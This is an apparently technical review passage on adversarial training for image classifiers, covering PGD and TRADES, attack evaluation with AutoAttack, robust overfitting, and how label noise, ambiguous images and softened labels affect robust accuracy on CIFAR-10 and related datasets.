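# Adversarial Training and Data Quality: Does Better Training Data Reduce the Harm of Adversarial Attacks?

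## How adversarial training uses its data, and what "quality" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would not. In the textbook case, changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice makes an image classifier that had labelled it correctly give a wrong label, often with high confidence. In adversarial training, the main defence, the developer alters each training example to increase the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version.

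Adversarial training is only a partial defence. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, the best classifiers label nearly all ordinary test images correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy on attacked images, a record at the time. Better training data might narrow the gap between ordinary and attacked images, but "better" has several meanings, and which one matters depends on how the training uses each example.

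Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Most CIFAR-10 work sets ε at 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some papers instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, and their figures are not comparable with these. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged.

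### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

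A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can move the score by 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, about 0.017. The attacker's changes are the same size as the random ones at every pixel, but they move the score about 55 times as far.

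Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and also tested it on neural networks. Their attack changes each pixel by a fixed amount, ε, using only the sign of the slope to choose the direction that raises the loss (the training measure of error). On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, their network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Adversarial training with the same attack cut that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. More varied data is therefore not enough by itself, since nearly all the protection came from choosing the worst alteration.

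The linear account is incomplete for deep networks, although the arithmetic above still explains why thousands of inputs help an attacker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input, by computing exactly where the network switches from one linear piece to another. The path from an image to its attacked version crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction did.

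### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula, which the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right).$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $L$ the loss. The inner part looks for the change within the budget that hurts most. The outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low even so. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps up the loss. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, and that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of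 Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, kept for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw an image and its label, and add a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget: wherever the total change exceeds 8/255, cut it to 8/255. Repeat the move and the cut until there have been ten of each.
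4. Compute the loss on the attacked image, still with the original label, and update the weights to reduce it.

In practice, the computer does this for a thousand or more images at once. Ten moves of 2/255 can cross the whole permitted range from any starting point. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, they also make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

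Updating the weights at the attacked image might not reduce the worst-case loss, since changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, by which the slope at the inner maximum gives a valid direction of descent. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Adversarial training lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training, and gave it 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

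The fourth step uses the photograph's original label, and nobody checks that it still fits the attacked image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking a labeller about new points, except that a rule replaces the labeller and copies the label of the nearest known example. The same label therefore applies to every image within ε of the photograph, which is a good reason to expect a wrong label to do more damage here than in ordinary training.

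Much current work replaces the plain loss with TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

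$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x+\delta)).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions before and after the attack, and β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets the weight of this penalty. With a small network on CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% natural and 26.5% robust accuracy; β = 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%; β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Most of the gain in robustness came between β = 0.1 and β = 1. Between β = 1 and β = 5, robust accuracy rose by 5.9 points while natural accuracy fell by 5.3. The second term contains no label, so it can also be used with unlabelled images, and a wrong label affects training directly only through the first term.

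### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed much of this problem to how researchers used PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make the attack fail. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the slope of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the model's decisions.

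AutoAttack, their replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, though it scored 89% against the cross-entropy attack alone. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only from 47% to 44%.

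Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, but it has become the standard test. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it and already covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared. For adversarially trained models, the gap between a careful PGD test and AutoAttack is usually small, about one point in Bartoldson and colleagues' experience. But many claimed benefits of better data are also small, so PGD and AutoAttack figures do not belong in the same comparison.

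When training stops matters even more. In ordinary deep learning, extra passes through the data seldom hurt accuracy, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that they hurt it badly in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the training loss kept improving. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues saw it on four image datasets, most severely on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs, where robust accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes to the size of the model prevented it.

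Keeping the best earlier version of the model was enough to recover the lost robust accuracy and bring plain PGD training level with the published TRADES result (43.2% robust error against 43.4%). This makes it harder to credit an improvement to the data. If a model trained on a cleaned dataset finished with 54% robust accuracy, it would be more than five points above the final model of Rice and colleagues but almost three points below their best one.

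### Five meanings of quality

In the simplest sense, high-quality data has correct labels. Quality can also mean that the examples are unambiguous. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, labeling it as either isn't exactly wrong, but neither label gives the model much information. Mislabeled and ambiguous examples are easy to confuse because both appear as hard examples during training. A mislabeled example needs a new label, but an ambiguous one may have no correct label.

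A third sense of quality is whether the data's features survive perturbation. In the linear example, the attacker succeeded by slightly changing thousands of weak signals at once. Even when every label is correct, training images can contain patterns that correlate with the class but that a change of 8/255 can erase or reverse. A model trained on such images will use these patterns, which makes it accurate but fragile.

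Realism is the fourth sense, and it arises because many recent training sets consist largely of generated images. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes the procedure, one passes the real and the generated images through a network called Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 features for each image. One then fits a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian) to each set and measures the distance between the two curves:

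$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real (r) and generated (g) images. Lower is better. Bartoldson and colleagues' generators ranged from 35.54, for a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image step by step) cut off after five steps, down to 1.65.

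FID is convenient but rather crude. It compares only means and covariances, so two quite different sets of images can get a perfect score of zero. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example with a single Gaussian and a mixture of four. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that the score changes with the resizing method and with JPEG compression, and that it can disagree with human judgement. FID also misses two things that matter for adversarial training. It ignores labels, so labelling every cat image "dog" would not change the score. It also doesn't measure whether images add new information, so exact copies of the real images would score zero.

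That last case involves the fifth sense of quality, coverage, which is whether the training set includes the kinds of input the model will receive in use. Coverage can conflict with the other senses. A curator who keeps only sharp, typical, unmistakable photographs gets clean labels and little ambiguity, but discards the unusual cases that the model most needs to be trained on.

### Which properties researchers have linked to robustness

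*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affects robustness, selected after screening 4,359 from the leading machine-learning, vision, language and security venues. It groups their findings under eight properties of the data.

| Property | What it describes | Reported link with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Size of the training set | Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning |
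| Dimensionality | Number of input features | More features give the attacker more room |
| Distribution | Overall statistical shape of the data | Some shapes allow more robustness than others |
| Density | Closeness of examples within a class | Denser classes are more robust; attacks succeed more in sparse regions |
| Separation | Distance between classes | Greater distance helps |
| Concentration | How quickly a set of errors grows when every point in it may move by ε | High concentration caps the robustness any model can reach |
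| Label quality | Correctness and detail of labels | Wrong labels and coarse labels both hurt |
| Domain-specific | In practice, image frequency: how sharply pixel values vary across a picture | A varied mix of frequencies helps |

Some experiments isolate the effect of the data quite well. In one that Xiong and colleagues describe, researchers smoothed or saturated the images in two standard datasets but kept the content recognisable. Natural accuracy stayed the same while robust accuracy changed. In another, researchers enlarged handwritten digits until they had as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained on the digits were still more robust, which suggests that density matters more than the number of pixels.

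The eight properties overlap only partly with the five senses of quality. Label quality covers the first sense directly, and density in sparse regions is close to coverage. But separation, dimensionality and concentration depend largely on the task itself, so a curator has limited control over them. Removing training examples that sit too near another class has made nearest-neighbour classifiers more robust, but Xiong and colleagues warn that this does not carry over to more complex classifiers, because removing examples from the training set does not change how close the classes are in the real world.

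The survey addresses ambiguity mostly indirectly. Several groups have used concentration to estimate the highest robust accuracy that any model could reach on CIFAR-10, and their first estimates were far above what existing models achieved. A later estimate that accounted for label uncertainty was much closer. Some of the apparent room for improvement may therefore be due to images that have no clear label.

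Most of the 77 papers ran their experiments only on images, and many of the proofs assume simple synthetic data, such as a mixture of two Gaussians. Few papers vary more than one property of the data at a time, though the properties interact. Cutting the number of features, for example, can also bring the classes closer together. Xiong and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much label noise a real dataset contains, and they list the quality of unlabelled images as a question that still needs research.

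## Wrong labels, in the dataset and made by the attack

Training labels can be wrong because people mislabeled the photographs, or because an attack altered a photograph so much that its originally correct label no longer fits. In ordinary training, a modest number of wrong labels does surprisingly little harm to natural accuracy. The harm to robust accuracy can be much greater, for a mostly geometric reason.

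### How one memorised mistake exposes its neighbours

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and a large network trains until it fits every label in the training set. The network must now output "dog" for that exact image. It may do so only in a tiny region around the image, where new photographs almost never land by chance, so natural accuracy hardly falls. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. But an attacker can push any cat photograph within ε of the mislabelled one into that region, even if the region is a single point.

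Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this argument into a theorem, but they had to assume that the data sits in dense clusters, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Their version needs four quantities:

- η, the noise rate, is the chance that a training label is wrong.
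- ρ is the attacker's budget.
- N, the covering number, is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover every possible input.
- Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker with budget ρ can cause an error on a randomly drawn input.

Take a problem with two classes and a training set of $m$ examples. If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The result holds for any kind of model and any training method. The proof goes as follows:

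1. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the data. Consider only inputs from that class.
2. Cover them with at most N balls of radius ρ/2, and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of their probability. The discarded balls hold less than half in total, so the dense balls that remain hold at least half.
3. Each training example from this class has a chance of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given dense ball with a wrong label. When $m$ is as large as the theorem requires, every dense ball very probably contains at least one such example.
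4. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. The attacker can therefore move any input in a dense ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. Half of one half of the data is a quarter.

The share of images open to attack depends heavily on N. With 1% label noise, a training set of 50,000 images has 500 wrong labels. If the images are spread evenly over 100 regions, each containing one class and small enough for the attacker to move between any two images inside it, each region contains five wrong labels on average. The chance that a region contains none is $(1 - 0.01/100)^{50{,}000}$, or about 0.7%. More than 99% of the regions therefore contain a wrong label, and nearly every image is open to attack, though natural accuracy could still be close to 100%. With a million regions, the 500 wrong labels fall in at most 500 regions, or 0.05% of them.

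The theorem needs more data than this calculation because it allows uneven regions and requires a wrong label in every dense one. With N = 100 and 1% noise, it needs about 660,000 examples for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

### Why the bound does not explain real images

Real images require far more than a million regions, because the covering number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need at least $10^{784}$ examples for a budget of 0.2. The theorem is true, but it guarantees nothing for realistic datasets, even though label noise visibly harms robustness in networks trained on 50,000 digits.

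If real images fill only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel values, far fewer balls would cover them. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, in which networks reached 80% adversarial error with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10% noise at a budget of 0.004. If the data had $k$ dimensions, multiplying the budget by four should make up for dividing the noise by $4^k$. In the experiments it made up for dividing the noise by seven, which gives a $k$ of about 1.4. That is surely too low for photographs of cats and ships.

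A better proof wouldn't close the gap either, because Paleka and Sanyal construct a counterexample. Its inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, and its classifier is wrong only at the exact mislabelled points. Even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, the mislabelled points lie so far apart that an attack can move hardly any input onto one, and adversarial risk tends to zero. Any stronger theorem therefore has to assume something about the data or about how the model learns.

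Paleka and Sanyal infer that the missing factor is inductive bias, the tendencies of the network and its training algorithm that determine which of the many perfectly fitting classifiers is learned. They illustrate this with data along a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a mislabelled point with a pocket that covers just that point, or with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line only at that point and whose head spreads out just above the line. Both classifiers have the same natural accuracy, but with the T, a small upward shift changes the answer for every point below the head. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that real networks behave more like the T, so that a realistic number of examples is enough to do serious damage, but they did not prove this even for networks with one hidden layer.

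### Injected errors and human errors

The experiments of Sanyal and colleagues fit the geometric account well. In the simplest, they took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, flipped some of the labels and trained a small network. When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise the mislabelled ones, and both natural and adversarial error stayed low. When the pixel noise was stronger, the network used the noise pattern in each image to fit every label. Its natural error then stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates, while its adversarial error rose sharply.

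Sanyal and colleagues also found that most successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose sharply with the share of random labels, while natural error rose much more slowly.

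Paleka and Sanyal tested whether human labelling mistakes make a network as easy to attack as random ones do. They trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) completely, using three sets of labels: the originals, labels from human annotators, and labels with as many errors as the human ones but placed at random. The human labels, decided by a majority vote among three people for each image, were wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the random errors made the network easier to attack than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

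Their explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual images. An unusual image has few neighbours, so a pocket around it exposes few other images to attack. In support of this, the images that annotators got wrong scored higher than their class average on a measure of atypicality. Uniform random noise also mislabels images in crowded regions. Paleka and Sanyal prove that it does at least half as much harm as an adversary who chooses which points to mislabel, provided that the random noise has twice the attack budget and somewhat more data. Researchers who inject uniform noise are therefore testing something near the worst case, and cleaning up real human errors will probably help less than their results suggest.

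Wrong labels are also not the main reason ordinary networks are fragile. Sanyal and colleagues write that practical classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing noisy labels is not enough to make them robust. They attribute part of the remaining vulnerability to poor internal representations, and found that more detailed labels help. They trained one network on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and merged its outputs into the coarse classes, then compared it with a network trained directly on the coarse classes. The first network was harder to attack at every budget, although the coarse labels were all correct and only less informative.

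### Benign overfitting in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly what happens when a model fits noise. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) considers a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the standard choice is the set with the smallest overall size. The labels are numbers with random errors rather than classes, and the attacker can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to α.

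If $\hat\theta$ denotes the fitted weights, such an attacker can shift the prediction by as much as $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. Consequently

$$R_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{std}} + \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2,$$

where $R_{\text{std}}$ is the average squared error on unaltered inputs, measured against the true function, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the same error under attack. Hao and Zhang prove that, under the conditions for benign overfitting and unless the label noise is very small, $R_{\text{std}}$ tends to zero as the data grows while $R_{\text{adv}}$ tends to infinity. This happens even though the true function is itself robust.

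The model fits the wrong labels by putting weight on a huge number of weak directions in the data. An ordinary input has almost no component along any of them, so these directions barely affect normal predictions. But an attacker can change an input along their combined direction, much as the attacker in the linear classifier example combined thousands of tiny pixel changes.

Without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and can't be larger than them, so a model that fits its training data perfectly remains robust. This is probably the clearest theoretical case for correct labels, since it attributes the damage to the noise rather than the perfect fit.

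Hao and Zhang show that, under some further conditions, penalising large weights (ridge regression) strongly enough to control adversarial risk makes the ordinary error shrink far more slowly as data accumulates. They extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks, but only when training barely moves the weights and the network behaves almost like a linear model, which is not how CIFAR-10 classifiers train.

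### Adversarial training memorises fewer wrong labels

All of these results concern models that fit their wrong labels. Adversarial training spreads a wrong label over a whole region, but it also makes that label harder to learn. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, attribute this to smoothing. Training on attacked images pushes the network to give the same answer everywhere near each image. Correctly labelled images usually surround a mislabelled one, so the network struggles to learn a separate region for it.

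Zhu and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. By the end of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), ordinary training had fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, and its natural test accuracy had risen and then fallen. Adversarial training fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones and avoided most or all of the late fall in test accuracy. The wrong labels still did some harm on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST adversarial training performed about as well as it would have without them.

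The same effect provides a way to find wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues count how many steps PGD needs before the model's prediction differs from the given label. If one step is enough, the label is probably wrong. They found this count at least as good as the usual criterion, the size of the loss. It also picks out rare but correctly labelled images, so deleting everything it flags would remove some good data.

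Adversarial training only partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of them from the group with random labels. But 15% of MNIST is at least 7,500 images, and nine in ten random labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network had still fitted most of the wrong labels.

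*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou et al., 2021) proves a guarantee for linear classifiers trained on noisy labels. When the attack budget limits the Euclidean size of the change, adversarial training with a suitable loss reaches a robust error within a constant factor of the best possible. For the per-pixel budgets common in image work, the factor grows with the fourth root of the number of input values, which is about 7 for a CIFAR-10 image.

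Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training copes with wrong labels better than ordinary training does, but their comparison concerns natural accuracy. In *Nrat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured robust accuracy. They injected 20% and 40% label noise into CIFAR-10 and tested three forms of adversarial training, including plain PGD training and TRADES. With every method, natural and robust accuracy both fell significantly as the noise increased. With noisy labels, natural accuracy also began to fall after a certain epoch, which did not happen with clean labels.

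Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the loss. They use one whose values over all K possible labels always add up to the same constant C. If a share η of labels flips evenly to the other classes, the expected loss becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)L(f(x),y)+\frac{\eta C}{K-1}.$$

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. Cross-entropy lacks this property. Chen and colleagues use their loss in TRADES, which applies the labels only to unaltered images, and report results that match or beat recent methods. The formula assumes that label errors are spread evenly, but people tend to confuse similar classes, such as trucks and cars. When errors are uneven, the theory needs a nearly perfect classifier, which no one has for attacked images.

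The length of training also matters when labels are wrong. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that test accuracy peaks before the network fits the noisy labels, with both PGD training and TRADES. At 80% noise, PGD training fails to converge. But robust overfitting also appears when every label in the dataset is correct, so annotator mistakes can't be its only cause.

### Labels that the attack makes wrong

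Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, propose that the attack itself creates label errors. They treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities. A clear photograph of a cat might be 99% cat, while the attacked version might look slightly more like a dog and be only 90% cat. Adversarial training still labels it "cat" with full certainty. Across many such images, about 10% of the labels are in effect wrong, even though no annotator made a mistake. Small distortions can add up to a lot of label noise because the attack distorts every image in the training set.

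They also derive a lower bound on this noise. For an idealised attack that takes one step against the true probabilities, and ignoring a term for sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M.$$

Here $q$ is the data quality, the average probability that an unaltered image belongs to its labelled class. $L$ limits how fast the true probabilities change from image to image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ describe how sharply they curve. The leading term grows with the attacker's budget and shrinks as the data becomes less ambiguous. Raising $q$ from 95% to 99% cuts this term to a fifth. Nobody knows the other constants for real photographs, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

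Both predictions held in experiments on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting weakened when Dong and colleagues reduced the budget, and also when they kept it at 8/255 but trained only on images that an ensemble of models classified with high confidence. That selection removes ambiguous examples as well as any mislabeled ones.

Dong and colleagues tested the cause more directly in a separate experiment. They attacked 5,000 training images once, using a model that had already gone through adversarial training, and then trained a new network on those fixed images with no further attacks. At large attack budgets, such as 16/255, the network overfitted badly. When they replaced the attack with random Gaussian noise, it did not overfit, even with noise as large as 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. Evidently, the change has to push the image towards another class to cause overfitting,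 and changing the pixels is not enough.

If the noise account is right, adversarial training should also show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again if training goes on long enough. This can happen in ordinary training when many labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues ran adversarial training for far longer than usual, and in a fairly large network robust error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it only fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. Ordinary training on noisy labels depends on model size in the same way. This supports the noise account, although a match between two curves is weaker evidence than the experiment with Gaussian noise.

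### Softer labels

If the attacked image is only 90% cat, the natural remedy is a label that reflects this. Nobody can ask annotators about every attacked image, but Dong and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained model's own predictions approximate the true probabilities. They first train such a model as a teacher, then train a second one on labels of the form

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, f_{\text{teacher}}(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y.$$

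A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the teacher's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much the new label relies on the teacher rather than the original label $y$. Earlier work had used this technique, called distillation, with fixed values. Dong and colleagues instead chose the values of $T$ and $\lambda$ that best predicted the labels of attacked images held back from training. For CIFAR-10, this gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. They measured the results below with AutoAttack at 8/255.

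| Dataset | Labels | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Natural accuracy at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Softened | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.46% |

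Softened labels almost eliminate robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, they shrink the fall in robust accuracy from the best to the final model from 5.93 points to 0.25, compared with 2.43 for distillation with the earlier fixed values. But Rice and colleagues showed that keeping the best earlier version of the model avoids most of that fall. Against that stronger baseline, softened labels add between 1.1 and 1.7 points, much less than the 7.4-point gap between the two final CIFAR-10 models. They also improve natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

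Radio signals allow a better test of the idea, because researchers can calculate the correct probabilities instead of relying on a teacher model's estimates. Maroto Morales (2024), in *The influence of data on adversarial robustness*, studied how models recognise the way a transmitter has encoded a signal. Training on labels calculated by maximum likelihood made the models more robust, including in channel conditions not seen in training. For images, where no such calculation exists, Maroto Morales used distillation and found that the gains depended on the amount and quality of the data.

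Cruder ways of softening labels do much less. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of probability from the given class and spreads it evenly over all classes, so the label for a blurred cat gives truck the same probability as dog. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), smoothing raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from 52.31% to at most 53.02% under a strong PGD attack with ten restarts. When the same attack used a different loss, the best gain was 0.35 points, and the heaviest smoothing gave slightly lower accuracy than no smoothing.

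Smoothing can even reduce robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports this result for extra images labelled by a classifier, where smoothing was meant to compensate for the classifier's mistakes. The reduction had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. Without adversarial training, most of smoothing's apparent benefit is illusory. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that a smoothed model's defence depended on the attack's step size and number of steps, and that three improved versions of PGD almost destroyed it.

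*NoiLIn* (2021) proposes deliberately injecting label errors, gradually, during adversarial training to make the model more robust. This is compatible with cleaning the dataset. If the errors change from one pass to the next, the network has no fixed mistake to memorise, and on average the labels it trains on are close to softened labels.

### When people misread the attacked image too

Dong and colleagues inferred the label mismatch from theory and training curves. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for it directly by asking people to label attacked images. Their best model withstood AutoAttack on 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 classified the other 2,629 images in their attacked form and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

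On average, human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and it was at least 21% lower for every rater. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, and so estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling their scaling laws predict for models. GPT-4 recognised 44.12% of the 2,629 images, equivalent to 85.31% overall.

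Because raters can guess correctly by luck or make mistakes, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid, meaning that it still matched its label, if at least two of the four raters named the original class or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most of the raters chose the same wrong class as the model. Some of these clearly show an object of another class. The others show nothing that people could identify reliably.

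Removing the invalid images changes the benchmark as follows:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images put a perfect score out of reach and make the model look further from perfect than it is, but they don't explain why it does worse than people.

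The figures are rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and people outside it might have judged the images differently. Every removed image was one the model had misclassified, so removing images could only raise its score. The raters never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the model classified correctly. Some of those may also be invalid, in which case the model gets credit for an answer that no person would give. A fair benchmark would need to check validity independently of the model being tested.

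The problem may also get worse as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack a robust network fooled people more often than images made to attack an ordinary one. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with changes that people can't see, but fooling a robust one often requires making a picture of a cat look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues also found, in preliminary tests, that the attacks used during training produce invalid images. The model then learns to label a picture as a cat when people would see a dog or no recognisable object.

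## Ambiguous and atypical training examples

A correctly labelled photograph can still be a poor training example. Some photographs are ambiguous. For example, a distant ship against a grey sky may look as much like an airplane as a ship. Others are atypical, such as a photograph of a cat in an odd pose, which clearly shows a cat but resembles few other cat photographs in the dataset. Hard images of both kinds usually help ordinary training but often don't help adversarial training, although this depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and how the developer handles the hard images.

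### Ranking images by how reliably a network learns them

The most direct test comes from the team that traced label noise to the attack itself. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, score each training image by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies the image correctly while under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\bigl|\{\,t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\,\}\bigr|.$$

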